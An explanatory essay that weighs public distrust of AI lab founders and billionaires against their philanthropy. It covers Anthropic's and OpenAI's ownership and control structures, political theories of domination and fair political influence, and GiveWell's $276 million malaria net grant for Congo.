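# Billionaires, AI labs and distrust: weighing philanthropy against concentrated power

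## Who holds wealth and power in AI, and what distrust means

Frontier AI labs are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. In late 2026 a handful lead the field, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Investors' expectations of very large profits from AI have made the founders and early shareholders of the labs, and of suppliers such as the chipmaker Nvidia, extremely rich. Some of these people and companies spend heavily on elections. Some have also promised to give away most of their money, and hundreds of millions of people use the labs' products for free. Commentators disagree about whether the public should distrust these people and companies, and about how much the gifts and free products should count in their favor.

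When Forbes magazine first listed the 400 richest Americans, in 1982, their combined wealth was $92 billion. By 2025 it was $6.6 trillion, the economist Paul Krugman notes in *Democracy in an Age of Powermaxxing*. Consumer prices rose a little more than threefold over that period, so the real increase is roughly twentyfold, though many of the people on the list changed. AI has added a worry about power to the older worry about money. Concentration of power here means that a few people can decide matters that affect many, with little need for others' consent or cooperation. People inside the industry worry about it too. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has warned of a concentration of wealth that could "break society", and OpenAI wrote in a policy blueprint that AI could leave both power and wealth in fewer hands, according to Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks*.

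### Fortunes made of shares

Almost all of this wealth is in shares. When a newspaper puts a founder's fortune at $20 billion, it has multiplied the number of shares he owns by the latest price, so the figure changes with the price.

Elon Musk is the extreme case. He runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, which also owns his AI business, xAI. He became the first person worth a trillion dollars in June 2026, when SpaceX first sold shares to the public (CBS News, *Elon Musk becomes the world's first trillionaire with SpaceX's IPO*). SpaceX shares then slumped, but on October 5 they rose along with Tesla's, and Musk gained $65 billion in a day to reach $1.04 trillion (The Straits Times, *Musk is a trillionaire again as SpaceX claws back post-IPO slump*, 2026). By the end of November, Bloomberg's index of billionaires put his wealth at $891 billion, still more than twice that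 of Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos (International Business Times, *10 Richest Men In The World*, 2026). On December 3 it was back above $900 billion (NEWSru.co.il, *BBI*, 2026).

Musk lost about $150 billion between early October and late November, which is close to the entire fortune of Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia. One week in November, Nvidia's shares fell 9.3% after the Democrats won the midterm elections and investors began to fear tighter rules on data centers. Huang's wealth is nearly all in Nvidia stock, so it fell 9.1%, or $15.1 billion, to $150.9 billion, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang drops from world’s top 10 richest after Nvidia chips sell-off* (2026). These fortunes depend partly on investors' guesses about what governments will allow.

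Owners of paper wealth can still sell some of it, borrow against it or donate it. But nobody could turn $900 billion of stock into $900 billion of cash, because selling that much would push the price down.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went public on November 19. It offered 980 million shares at $83 each, or about $81 billion in total. The company newly issued all but about 24 million of them (Anthropic, 2026). It entered the market at a record valuation of $1.5 trillion, the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). The market reached that valuation by applying the price buyers paid for 5 or 6% of the shares to all the rest.

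Seven co-founders hold nearly equal stakes of about 240 million shares each, or 1.4% of the company, and about 10% between them. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, worked out those percentages from the company's filing and valued each stake at around $14 billion, using the $58.90 a share that private investors had paid in the spring. At $83 the same stake is worth about $20 billion. Had the market reached the $2 trillion that some on Wall Street expected, it would have been about $28 billion. (The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity.)

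OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has no public share price, so its valuation comes from private deals. Deutscher's *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (2026) gives the most recent figure. It is less firm than Anthropic's because the new money amounted to less than 1% of the company's supposed value. OpenAI's ownership also differs from Anthropic's. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints the for-profit company's board and holds a large stake in the company. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) values that holding as of the end of 2025, before the latest round, so it is probably worth a good deal more today. When OpenAI reorganized in October 2025, it put the foundation's stake at about 26% and Microsoft's at about 27%, though share issues since then will have diluted both.

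Google's AI work belongs to its parent company, Alphabet. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, own a minority of Alphabet's shares but hold a majority of its votes. Mark Zuckerberg has the same kind of control over Meta.

### Owning, voting and running

Page, Brin and Zuckerberg can control companies they mostly do not own because a share's claim on the company's value can be legally separated from its vote on the company's affairs. Running the company is a third, distinct role. Anthropic has separated these three things more thoroughly than most companies. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out the arrangements, and four situations illustrate who matters under them.

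Any profit the company pays out goes to the owners of Class A stock, which the public can buy, and Class N stock, which mostly belongs to business partners such as Amazon and Google.

If the directors put a sale of the company to a shareholder vote, the seven co-founders can decide the result as long as most of them agree. They jointly hold a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the vote but no claim on profits. The public's Class A shares carry one vote each, but together they can never exceed 49.9% of the vote. Amazon and Google hold Class N shares, which carry no vote except where the law requires one.

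Now suppose the board wants to dismiss the chief executive. A majority of its seats are in the gift of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that is meant to protect the company's public purpose and whose trustees have no financial stake in the outcome. (Founders and employees together can overrule the trust, on the reading of Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.)

When a new model is finished, Amodei and his managers ordinarily decide whether to release it. The trustees do not run daily operations, and few shareholders would hear about the decision before it was made.

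Because the controlling vote is separate from the money, the co-founders could give away 98% of their shares and still keep control, as Lichtenberg (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The finance professor Jay Ritter, whose data Lichtenberg cites, found that 41% of the companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, against about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. He also found that technology companies with several classes beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4. These returns are some comfort to shareholders, but they have little bearing on people who own no shares and live with what the company builds.

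Many people can also own part of a company without having any say in how it is run. If Anthropic joined the Nasdaq 100, funds that track the index would have to buy its stock, and one of those funds alone has about $457 billion invested, according to ABC News' *What investors should know about Anthropic's unusual IPO* (2026). Many Americans may soon own a small part of the company through a retirement account, perhaps without knowing it.

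A person can also run an AI company without owning equity in it. Sam Altman told a US Senate committee in 2023, while he was running OpenAI, that he had no equity in the company. Lists of the rich are therefore a poor guide to power over AI. Musk is about 45 times as wealthy as Amodei, but hardly anyone would say he has 45 times as much influence on how the technology develops.

### Trust, trustworthiness and two kinds of distrust

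Whether anyone should trust these people is a separate question, and it depends on what trust means. The political theorist Russell Hardin, in *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002), treated trust as a three-part relation in which one person trusts another to do a particular thing. A patient may trust a surgeon to operate on her but not to manage her savings. On Hardin's account, trust is a belief about the other party, and it is well founded when that party's interests include, or "encapsulate," one's own, usually because both sides want the relationship to continue. Trustworthiness is a fact about the other party that people can misjudge, as the clients who trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff did for decades.

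Hardin concluded that most citizens cannot trust large institutions in this strict sense, because they know too little about the people in charge and matter too little to them individually. They may still have confidence in an institution because of its record, or rely on it because they have no alternative. Someone who uses a free chatbot is in much the same position.

The philosopher Onora O'Neill, who has discussed trust since her 2002 Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, argues that people should aim to trust only the trustworthy, rather than to trust more in general. She asks whether someone is competent, honest and reliable in the matter at hand, and whether outsiders have evidence they can use to judge this. Making oneself vulnerable to others can provide such evidence. A shop that accepts returns without question gives its customers some power over it, which is a better reason to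 trust it than a slogan.

Distrust, like trust, can be warranted or unwarranted, and it can rest on two different grounds. Personal distrust means not relying on someone because of evidence about their motives, competence or conduct. Structural distrust means not relying on someone because nothing would stop or correct them if they acted badly, whatever their character. A bank that finds a cashier's till short three times has grounds for personal distrust. When the same bank requires two signatures on every large payment, it acts on structural distrust, and no employee need take offense because the rule applies to everyone, however honest. Hardin found structural distrust at the root of liberal politics. James Madison and others designed constitutions on the assumption that some officeholders would abuse their power.

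Ten years of honest conduct should weaken personal distrust of a founder, and a large gift that required real sacrifice might too. Neither reduces structural distrust. Only a working check can do that, such as a court, a regulator, or a board that is able and willing to say no. Someone can therefore admire all seven of Anthropic's founders and still object to their 50.1%, or dislike them and still accept the arrangement if the trustees' power over the board is as strong in practice as it is on paper.

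Writers often conflate distrust of billionaires as people with distrust of the system that gives them power. Krugman judges the people when he calls the causes that billionaires favor "on average loathsome", though he allows that some of the very rich are public-spirited. He also describes a spiral in which low taxes enlarge fortunes and larger fortunes buy lower taxes. That argument is structural and would hold even if most billionaires were decent, so a reply to Krugman needs to specify which claim it addresses.

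### Public opinion and the count of emails

Polls can show that distrust is widespread, but not whether it is warranted or a panic, because they record only what people say about their trust. A question such as "do you trust AI companies?" also omits what the companies are being trusted to do, which Hardin thought essential. O'Neill adds that people who tell a pollster they distrust an institution often go on relying on it.

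Subject to that caution, the mood in the United States has turned against the AI industry. The Democratic pollster David Shor has found voters souring on AI and the companies that build it. He thinks they experience AI and the cost of living as one threat from a rigged system. In *AI is the Democratic Party's Next Villain*, the political scientist Andrew Hall (2026) cites that polling and analyzes roughly 280,000 fundraising emails sent by candidates since 2017. He reasons that campaigns constantly test such messages and keep the language that brings in donations.

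In 2017 and 2018, around 5% of Democratic emails mentioned billionaires. The share reached 14% in 2019, when Elizabeth Warren and Bernie Sanders were running for president, then fell to 4–5% during Joe Biden's term. After Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, where technology executives sat in the front row, the share quadrupled, peaked above 20%, and has since stayed around 15%. Nearly all the mentions are hostile.

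Only about 0.7% of Democratic emails in 2026 are substantively about AI, though that is triple the share of a year earlier, and nearly 40% of the Democratic members of Congress who send such emails have mentioned it at least once. Hall read all 73 of the 2026 emails on the subject and then had an AI model, Claude Fable, sort them by topic. Sixty-three present AI as a threat. The largest group, 26% (19 emails), treats it as an instrument of money, oligarchy and corruption, while 12% are about jobs. With so few emails, the ranking of topics could easily change.

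The rise in talk of billionaires is much too large for that problem to explain. Hall's count has other limits, most of which he states himself. The archive misses some politicians, especially in earlier years, and his sorting of senders by party is imperfect. Republican emails against technology companies surged similarly around 2021, over social media "censorship", then faded without producing a clear policy, and Hall suspects that parties out of power may be more inclined to send this kind of message. The main limit is that the count measures what campaigns believe will move their donors. The economist Tyler Cowen has called the mood "billionaire derangement syndrome", while Krugman thinks it overdue, and Hall's numbers are compatible with either view.

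### Three positions and what divides them

Some people think concentrated power warrants distrust whoever holds it, because good character is no substitute for checks on that power. Defenders of the donors and the labs reply that people who give away fortunes, offer useful tools for free and accept some limits on themselves have earned credit and some trust. A third group argues that advanced AI makes concentrated power a catastrophic risk, because it could let a few people do without everyone else's cooperation.

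These positions overlap, and one person can hold parts of all three. They part on the following questions:

- Does money buy political outcomes, or mostly access and advertising?
- How much of the promised giving will reach the public, and when?
- Does a large gift reduce the donor's power, or extend it into new areas?
- Are free AI products and published research a benefit to everyone, or a way of winning customers?
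- Do the labs' promises and unusual governance bind them when keeping a promise is expensive?
- Can governments hold these companies to account, and are they willing to?
- Can any amount of good done make up for power that nobody can check, or are the two not on the same scale?

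## The argument that concentrated power warrants distrust whoever holds it

The case for structural distrust applies even to billionaires and AI executives who behave well. Its standard example is a slave whose kind master never punishes him and lets him spend his days as he pleases. Roman republicans still counted the slave as unfree, because he could do as he liked only while his master allowed it.

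The philosopher Philip Pettit, in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, builds a theory of freedom on this example and defends it against two older ones. For Thomas Hobbes, a person was unfree only when something blocked what he wanted to do. Isaiah Berlin pointed out that a prisoner could then free himself by learning to like prison. For Berlin, freedom required all of a person's options to be open, like unlocked doors, including those he didn't want to use. Pettit adds that if a doorkeeper can shut any of the doors at will, the person walking through them depends on the doorkeeper's mood even when every door is open.

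Pettit defines domination as being subject to someone's power to interfere at will, whether or not they use it. An employer who can legally fire staff at will has this power even if he is lenient and would rather not have it.

Under this theory, a gift or free product that people can refuse only adds to their options. Pettit holds that an offer they cannot refuse reduces their freedom as a penalty would, however welcome it is. Most people can still refuse a free chatbot, but that would be harder if schools and employers came to assume that everyone used one.

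### Political influence and the limits on wealth

John Rawls was concerned with power over collective decisions, whereas Pettit starts from power over individual people. In his 1981 lecture *The Basic Liberties and Their Priority*, Rawls distinguished a liberty from its worth. A rich and a poor citizen may have the same right to speak or worship, but the rich one can do more with it. Rawls accepted this for most liberties, provided the inequality left the poorest with more than they would otherwise have. He thought the state need not, for example, pay for one believer's distant pilgrimage just because another believer's faith costs less to practice.

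He made an exception for the political liberties. Their "fair value" requires that everyone have a fair opportunity to hold office and influence political decisions, whatever their economic position. His main reason was that the political process has limited space. A neighbor's expensive pilgrimage does not stop anyone else from praying, but people with more money can combine to crowd others out of politics, and the laws that result shape everyone's prospects.

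Rawls thought that rule by the rich would be unfair even if it were perfectly honest. It doesn't require bribery, he wrote: "Shared political convictions and aims suffice." He was therefore dismayed by *Buckley v. Valeo*, the 1976 case in which the US Supreme Court struck down several limits on campaign spending. The court focused mostly on corruption and rejected outright the idea of restricting some people's speech to strengthen the relative voice of others.

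The philosopher Ingrid Robeyns (2019), in *What, if Anything, is Wrong with Extreme Wealth?*, proposes a more drastic remedy called limitarianism, the view that nobody should hold more money than a fully flourishing life requires. One of her arguments concerns democracy. A poor household that spends $100 on politics goes without something it needs, while a very rich one gives up almost nothing, so the rich are able and likely to buy influence. Robeyns says she objects to the effects of extreme wealth, not to rich people as such.

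None of the three gives the whole argument for structural distrust, but their work supports it in this form:

1. One person dominates another by holding a power to interfere in the other's choices at will and at little cost, even if he never uses it.
2. Political decisions are fair only if citizens, rich or poor, have a roughly equal chance of influencing them.
3. Very large fortunes, and control of technology that others need, give a few people either the power to interfere in others' lives at will or far more political influence than an ordinary citizen can have.
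4. Existing checks, such as elections, courts and competitors, do not reliably stop or correct these people.
5. Good character is no substitute for a check, because outsiders cannot be sure of it, it can change, and the power can pass to someone else.

Conclusion: the public has reason not to rely on the goodwill of these people, whoever they are, until something can stop or correct them.

The argument depends on the factual claims that wealth and technology confer such power and that the existing checks fail. Someone could accept all of the philosophy and still reject the conclusion by disputing either claim.

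Pettit allows large differences in wealth, and even in access to the mass media, as long as everyone can look everyone else in the eye without reason for fear or deference. A billionaire whose advertisements honestly persuade a million voters has taken away none of their options, so he may not dominate anyone, but he may still violate Rawls's standard. Complaints about election spending therefore rest mainly on Rawls, while complaints about dependence on a company rest mainly on Pettit.

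### The channels from wealth to power

Robeyns, following the political theorist Thomas Christiano, lists four ways rich people can gain political influence. They can fund parties and candidates, influence which candidates and issues voters get to consider, shape public opinion, and use their economic power to make some policies too costly to try. Writers on technology add control of infrastructure, knowledge that governments lack, and the choice of which technologies to develop.

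Donations give donors power through elections only if they change who stands, who wins or what the winners do. If rival donors' advertisements cancel out, a large donation buys little influence. In *The Limits of Limitarianism*, Caranti and Alì examine Robeyns's argument critically but accept that American research strongly supports a link between money and political influence. Donors may matter most before anyone votes. Robeyns argues that where candidates need a great deal of money to run, those who represent the interests of people with little to give seldom reach the ballot.

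Owning a newspaper or a social network matters if the owner can keep a story or an opinion from people who would otherwise see it, which depends on how easily they can find it elsewhere. Think tanks and sponsored research work more slowly. Robeyns cites the historian Daniel Stedman Jones, who traced how private money helped neoliberal ideas spread through universities and then into politics. Showing that sponsors have this power would require evidence that their money caused certain ideas to succeed, rather than going to ideas that were already succeeding.

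Wealth can influence policy without political spending. Icardi (2023), in *A Neo-Republican Argument for Limitarianism*, gives the example of a government that never proposes a higher top tax rate because it expects the rich to move their capital abroad. The threat has to be credible, which means that leaving must be easy for the owner and harmful to the country. An AI company can make such a threat much more credibly while it is deciding where to build a data center than after it has built one.

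Infrastructure is the channel most specific to AI. The economist Piergiuseppe Fortunato, in Social Europe's *Big Tech and Populism Share a Common Enemy* (2026), argues that market power can become a power to set rules, because a few firms' decisions about the design, price and availability of their models affect the hospitals, banks and public offices that depend on them. He does not measure this tendency. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, argues more specifically that dependence poses the greatest risk to people's rights when a service is important for taking part in economic or social life, the provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque, and nobody can get those decisions reviewed.

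The owner of a small translation business that runs on one lab's model has a doorkeeper in Pettit's sense if the lab can close her account without giving a reason and moving to another model would take months. Being able to switch in an afternoon would mean she had no such doorkeeper. Marciniak warns that a choice of models can be misleading, since several may depend on the same cloud provider or chip supplier.

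A company's expertise gives it power when officials cannot check what it tells them. Marciniak notes that researchers without industrial-scale computing power may be unable to reproduce or challenge claims about the most advanced systems. A regulator that relies on those researchers has the same problem. But a government can hire specialists, buy computing power or require companies to open their models to testing, so companies' expertise supports the argument for distrust only where governments have failed to take these steps.

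In *Power and Progress* (2023), excerpted as *It's time to rechart the course of technology*, the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that the most harmful effect of corporate power is on the direction of technology. Mechanized textile production made British factory owners rich in the 18th century, but workers' incomes did not rise for almost a hundred years. They say digital technology now leans too far toward automation and surveillance, and that the same advances could go into tools that show a teacher, during a lesson, where each student is struggling. Asked in the IMF's *Cafe Economics* (2025) whether a Big Tech oligarchy was a real concern, Johnson said it was perhaps not one in the traditional sense, but that he was concerned about who controls the vision of what technology can and should do.

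This part of their case has drawn the most ridicule. A review in Reason (2023) mocked the idea of a "hegemonic and monolithic" clique of technologists who have mesmerized journalists, politicians and academics. The economics writer Noah Smith found the book's account of power bewildering. The political scientist Henry Farrell replied to Smith in *Dr. Pangloss’s Panopticon* (Crooked Timber, 2024). He conceded some of Smith's historical points, such as those on Henry Ford's attitude to unions, but argued that Smith had not understood what the authors meant by power.

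The critics have a point, because persuading people is not in itself dominating them. Pettit counts deception and manipulation as interference, but an executive who talks a senator into sharing his enthusiasm has done neither. This channel supports the argument for distrust only if a wider public would have chosen another path and the decisions of a few firms closed it off. That is plausible for automation but very hard to prove, because the alternative technology was never built and can't be observed.

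Mordecai Kurz, an emeritus economist at Stanford, offers a reason to expect such power to last. In ordinary price competition, many firms survive on thin profits, but *How Capitalism Became a Threat to Democracy* (Kurz, 2024) argues that competition to develop a new technology leaves one winner or a few. His book *Private Power and Democracy's Decline* (2026) extends the argument to politics. In *Are Capitalism and Democracy Fundamentally Incompatible?*, an interview about the book, Zakarin describes Kurz's centers of private power as exercising control much as monarchies did in the Enlightenment.

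Kurz's claim that this power endangers democracy is open to dispute. The sociologist Lane Kenworthy, in *Capitalism, inequality, and democracy*, finds no crisis of democracy in Europe and the United States, where public support for democratic institutions has held up. But the argument for structural distrust can hold even if Kenworthy is right, because people can have reason to object to unequal influence long before it brings down a democracy.

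### Does it condemn governments too?

A state can tax, conscript and imprison people, which no AI company can do. If the capacity to interfere is enough for domination, the argument seems to count against every government, and perhaps against any group of neighbors who could together overpower the weakest household on their street.

Pettit responds to the case of the neighbors by arguing that domination comes in degrees and depends on how easily and safely someone can interfere. Neighbors who would go to prison for an assault have much less power over the household than their physical strength suggests. He concedes that any state strong enough to protect citizens from one another is probably strong enough to dominate them. It avoids doing so only if the citizens share control of it, through laws and entrenched rights that bind officials, through courts and a press in which people can contest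 decisions, and through elections that remove those in charge. His test is whether people who lose a political fight can put the result down to tough luck, without having to suspect that the system was rigged against them.

By that standard, only some governments warrant distrust. The argument also gives a reason to treat a company differently from a well-run state, since most people affected by an AI lab's decisions have no vote on who runs it. It does not imply that officials should take over the labs. Rawls wanted political parties to be independent of private wealth under capitalism and of the bureaucracy under socialism, and Acemoglu and Johnson say that government cannot be the center of innovation.

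If money distorts politics as badly as Robeyns and Kurz believe, the state also fails Pettit's test, and new powers for regulators may end up serving the people they are supposed to restrain. Icardi would therefore put political equality first. On her reading of Pettit, citizens who do not control the state cannot count on it to protect them from one another, so reducing the political influence of the rich has to come before, or at least along with, giving the state more power over companies.

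### Does power still dominate if rivals or courts limit it?

Pettit's definition implies that effective competition and law reduce domination, because a company that would lose customers or court cases by mistreating people cannot interfere with impunity. Marciniak agrees that a company's size is not wrongful in itself. *AI, Inequality, and Democratic Backsliding* (Timcke, 2025) describes two ways the AI market could develop. Open models and many small providers could keep it competitive, or a few companies with a lead in data and large models could buy up their challengers and take most of the profit. In the first case, much of the worry about dependence on a single lab would disappear.

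Defenders of the argument answer that competition protects customers but does little for everyone else. According to Marciniak, a shortage of grid capacity has delayed new housing in parts of London where data centers compete for the same electricity. Having a choice of chatbots does not help a family waiting for one of those homes. Competition also does not equalize political influence, since companies that compete for customers may want the same tax law.

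Law covers more people, but it needs someone to enforce it. In *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025), the legal scholar Scott Veitch draws on Paul Nemitz, an adviser to the European Commission, to explain why enforcement is hard. Large companies move easily across borders, while enforcement falls to many small agencies with few resources and narrow remits. Governments also buy these companies' products for policing and security and are reluctant to reveal how they use them. Veitch also argues that autonomous AI is escaping the distinction between legal and illegal altogether, but that goes too far, since a court can still fine the company that runs the system. With money and treaties, governments could fix many of the problems Nemitz describes. Where they do, the fourth premise becomes false and the argument for distrust no longer applies.

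### Does it justify distrusting the person?

The conclusion supports a demand for checks, not personal distrust of any founder. Icardi uses two imaginary citizens to show how little conduct matters here. Politico has modest means and spends everything he has on politics. Apolitico is very rich and takes no interest in it. Politico has more actual influence, yet Icardi concludes that Apolitico dominates him, because Apolitico could step in whenever he liked. She would sooner limit Apolitico's fortune than Politico's spending. She admits that this may seem counterintuitive, and some readers will take it as a reason to doubt the theory. In defense, she borrows a comparison with disarmament from the philosopher Christian Schemmel. She argues that limiting wealth, like taking weapons away, is more reliable than leaving it in place and forbidding its use in politics, and that it requires less spying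 on how the rich spend their money.

Many people who accept the need for checks will not want to go that far. Rawls called for public funding of campaigns and limits on contributions, as long as the rules favored no doctrine and burdened no group unduly. Critics of limitarianism raise what *The Expressive Injustice of Being Rich* calls the redundancy objection, that other principles already justify pursuing democratic equality, so a ceiling on wealth adds nothing. Robeyns replies that think tanks and private access to officials would escape any set of rules. But she allows that, after thorough reform, the remaining inequality of influence might be too small to worry about, and calls this an empirical question.

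A ceiling could also reduce tax revenue. Robeyns reports a consensus among public economists that a top income tax rate of about 70% raises the most revenue, so a rate of 100% would leave less money for urgent needs. The public may not support a ceiling either. In a Dutch survey that she helped conduct, 96.5% of respondents agreed that a household can have more than it needs for the fullest well-being, but most were very reluctant to let the government cap wealth.

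At AI companies, a ceiling on wealth would leave much of the problem unsolved. It might leave Anthropic's co-founders with their joint controlling vote, which is separate from their wealth. Under Pettit's theory, someone outside the group should be able to overrule or remove them, and the same would apply at a company whose founders had given away nothing.

The public can learn something about powerful people from how they respond to such a demand. A founder who accepts a check that could actually block his decisions gives some evidence of good faith. If he instead spends heavily to defeat every proposed check, people also have a reason to distrust him personally.

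## The argument that donors and AI labs deserve credit and some trust

Defenders of large donors start from the good that donations do. A child in the Democratic Republic of the Congo who sleeps under a donated mosquito net is safer whether or not anyone can overrule the donor. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander wrote one of the fullest defenses, *Against Against Billionaire Philanthropy* (2019), on his blog Slate Star Codex. He understood the concern about the power of the very rich but thought the movement against their charity would damage charity far more than it damaged billionaires.

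The defense makes four claims, and someone can accept any of them without the others:

- Large gifts save lives that governments neglect.
- Blanket hostility to rich donors discourages giving.
- Many private centers of power check the state and pay for things that majorities overlook.
- People who give away most of their wealth show something about their motives.

Many defenders also hold that the donors earned their money by being useful.

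### Fortunes as a reward for innovation

One reader of Alexander's essay commented that Jeff Bezos is a billionaire because Amazon can deliver any of twelve kinds of potato peeler in two days, a service that the reader and many others value. The policy writer Will Wilkinson argues more generally that the accumulation of innovations drives economic growth. Keating (2026) argues in *A Rich Man's Country?* that if there is no fraud or government favoritism, there is no ideal distribution of income by which to call a fortune too large.

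Alexander himself raised a serious doubt about this defense. If Bezos had not founded a central online store, someone else would have, so perhaps he deserves only a good salary for getting there slightly sooner. Another reader replied that Amazon was not the first company in most of its markets, and that Google, Microsoft or any big retailer could have built the same thing but didn't. That reply is fair for Amazon but weaker for AI, where several labs have released similar models within months of one another.

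Current Affairs' *Abolish Libertarians* (2019), an economist's attack on Wilkinson, cites the Sackler family, who made billions from opioids that did enormous harm. Their case shows that making a fortune doesn't prove someone benefited others, but their company pleaded guilty to federal crimes, so Keating's condition would exclude them. How much of an innovation's value reaches its users is another question. Rawls's objection to unequal political influence applies even to a fully deserved fortune.

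### The duty to give and what governments leave out

The moral philosopher Peter Singer argues that giving is a duty. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *The Ethics of Giving* (2009) summarizes his premises: suffering and death from lack of food, housing and health care are bad, people ought to prevent bad things when they can do so without great sacrifice, and donations to effective charities can prevent such suffering and death. Singer concludes that people with money to spare do wrong if they keep it. His *What Should a Billionaire Give-and What Should You?* proposes a sliding scale of giving for the top 10% of earners.

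This supports large gifts but makes praising the donors awkward. Progressive Economics' *Philanthropy and the super-rich* quotes Singer's observation that Bill Gates had given away nearly $30 billion and still had $53 billion, along with a house reportedly worth more than $100 million. Gates had given away more than a third of his fortune without needing to live any differently, so in Singer's view he had done part of what he owed.

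Alexander defends private giving on the grounds that it goes to neglected causes. He calculated that about 25% of billionaires' charitable spending went to global health and development, compared with about 0.9% of the US federal budget. A dollar in a billionaire's foundation was therefore much more likely to reach a very poor person than a dollar of tax. But although the government neglected these causes relative to its means, it still spent far more on them than billionaires did. Alexander's totals of $10 billion a year for billionaire philanthropy and $4 trillion for the budget imply $2.5 billion from billionaires and about $36 billion from the government.

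Alexander also estimated that the Gates Foundation may have saved ten million lives. He had lowered this figure because he expected the published numbers to be inflated, but he did not subtract the people other funders would have reached. A single program with published calculations is a better test.

### A worked example: malaria nets in Congo

In May 2026 GiveWell, a nonprofit that looks for the charities that do the most good per dollar, approved its largest grant so far, $276 million to the Against Malaria Foundation for insecticide-treated bed nets. The charity and its partners will hand out the nets across the Democratic Republic of the Congo between 2027 and 2029. Of the total, $212 million comes from the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, through their grantmaking organization, Coefficient Giving (2026), and GiveWell supplies the other $64 million. Moskovitz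 co-founded Facebook and was an early investor in Anthropic.

GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation — ITN Campaigns in DRC in 2027-2029 (May 2026)* (2026) forecasts that the grant will prevent about 67,000 deaths, at roughly $4,100 per death prevented. GiveWell reaches such figures by multiplying a series of smaller estimates, and its *Mass Distribution of Insecticide-Treated Nets (ITNs)* (2023) shows each step for Uganda.

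| Step | Estimate for Uganda |
|---|---|
| Cost of one net, delivered | $4.25 |
| Share of nets in use | 63% |
| People sleeping under each net | 1.8 |
| Share of them under five years old | 17% |
| Cost of covering one child under five | about $22 |
| Years of protection | 2 |
| Yearly risk of death from malaria without a net | 0.64% |
| Reduction in that risk with a net | 51% |
| Cost per death prevented, before adjustments | about $3,400 |
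| Cost per death prevented, after adjustments | about $5,000 |

At $22 a child, $1 million covers about 45,000 children for two years. Without nets, roughly 580 of them would die of malaria in that time, and the nets would prevent about half of those deaths. The main adjustment lowers this estimate by 32% for the chance that the money displaces spending by other funders. For Congo, GiveWell uses a higher risk of death, 0.88% a year, but nets there wear out after about 18 months.

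The evidence that bed nets work is strong. *Essential interventions for child health* reports a review of randomized trials which found that nets cut child deaths from all causes by 17%, or about 5.5 deaths a year (plausible range 3.4 to 7.7) for every 1,000 children protected. *Net Benefits* (Lim, Fullman and colleagues, 2011) used surveys from many countries and found lower child mortality where more households had nets.

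GiveWell then looked for the same effect in Congo. Provinces there hand out nets at different times, so its researchers compared households fairly near each other but on opposite sides of a province border, where only one side had recently received nets. Infections and child deaths were lower after a campaign, according to GiveWell's *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC*. GiveWell paid an independent researcher to repeat the analysis and was still reviewing the results when it described the grant.

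The number of children who die of malaria is much less certain, because records of causes of death are poor. GiveWell starts from models in which malaria directly causes 35.5% of deaths among Congolese children under five. It adds 0.57 indirect deaths for each direct one, to account for children weakened by malaria who then die of something else. That brings malaria's share to 56%, which GiveWell thinks could be wrong by 30% in either direction.

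*Effect of Investment in Malaria Control on Child Mortality in Sub-Saharan Africa*, an older study, provides a rough outside check on GiveWell's forecast. It estimated that every 1,000 extra nets saved 0.625 lives from 2002 to 2008, while GiveWell's forecast implies about 1.5. At the older rate, the same grant would prevent about 29,000 deaths, at about $9,600 each. The older estimate is lower partly because the study left out indirect deaths and covered a whole region in which Congo is one of the worst-affected countries. Even $9,600 is very low by the standards of rich countries, where governments accept safety rules that cost millions of dollars per life saved.

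GiveWell's best guess is that the grant will do 16 times as much good per dollar as its benchmark. The middle half of its range runs from 5.4 to 20.8 times. GiveWell normally funds nothing below 6, so by its estimate the grant has a little more than a one-in-four chance of missing its usual standard. These figures are forecasts, since the campaigns have not begun, and GiveWell expects fighting to force one or two campaigns to be cancelled.

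### What the donors added

The grant will buy about 92 million nets, but GiveWell credits it with only 46 million. Without the grant, the Global Fund, the world's largest funder of malaria programs, would have spent about $115 million buying and delivering nets in Congo. It will now spend about the same amount on delivery alone, so some of the donors' nets replace nets the Global Fund would have bought.

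GiveWell estimates that roughly 16 of Congo's 26 provinces would otherwise have had no campaign, while Coefficient Giving's announcement puts the number at 10. The Global Fund gives no country more than 10% of its malaria money, and about 11% of the world's malaria deaths occur in Congo. If Tuna and Moskovitz take credit in proportion to their share of the grant, they can claim about 51,000 of the 67,000 lives saved. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) credits its earlier grants through GiveWell with saving more than 100,000 lives, also on GiveWell's estimates.

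GiveWell's grant will cover about two-thirds of the cost of malaria nets in Congo. The first worry GiveWell lists is that other funders may respond by cutting their own malaria spending. Congolese officials will also have to plan around the decisions of a few people in California.

That dependence leads to the main objection. Critics concede that the gifts save lives but question who should make the decisions. The political scientist Rob Reich points out that voters can remove a government but cannot vote out the Gateses. The writer Anand Giridharadas, whom *Defending Philanthropy Against Democracy* quotes, says that democratic institutions, unlike private foundations, help people "on behalf of all, and in a context of equality". Other critics add that the public helps pay for these gifts through the tax that foundations avoid, which they put at 35% or more of the foundations' wealth.

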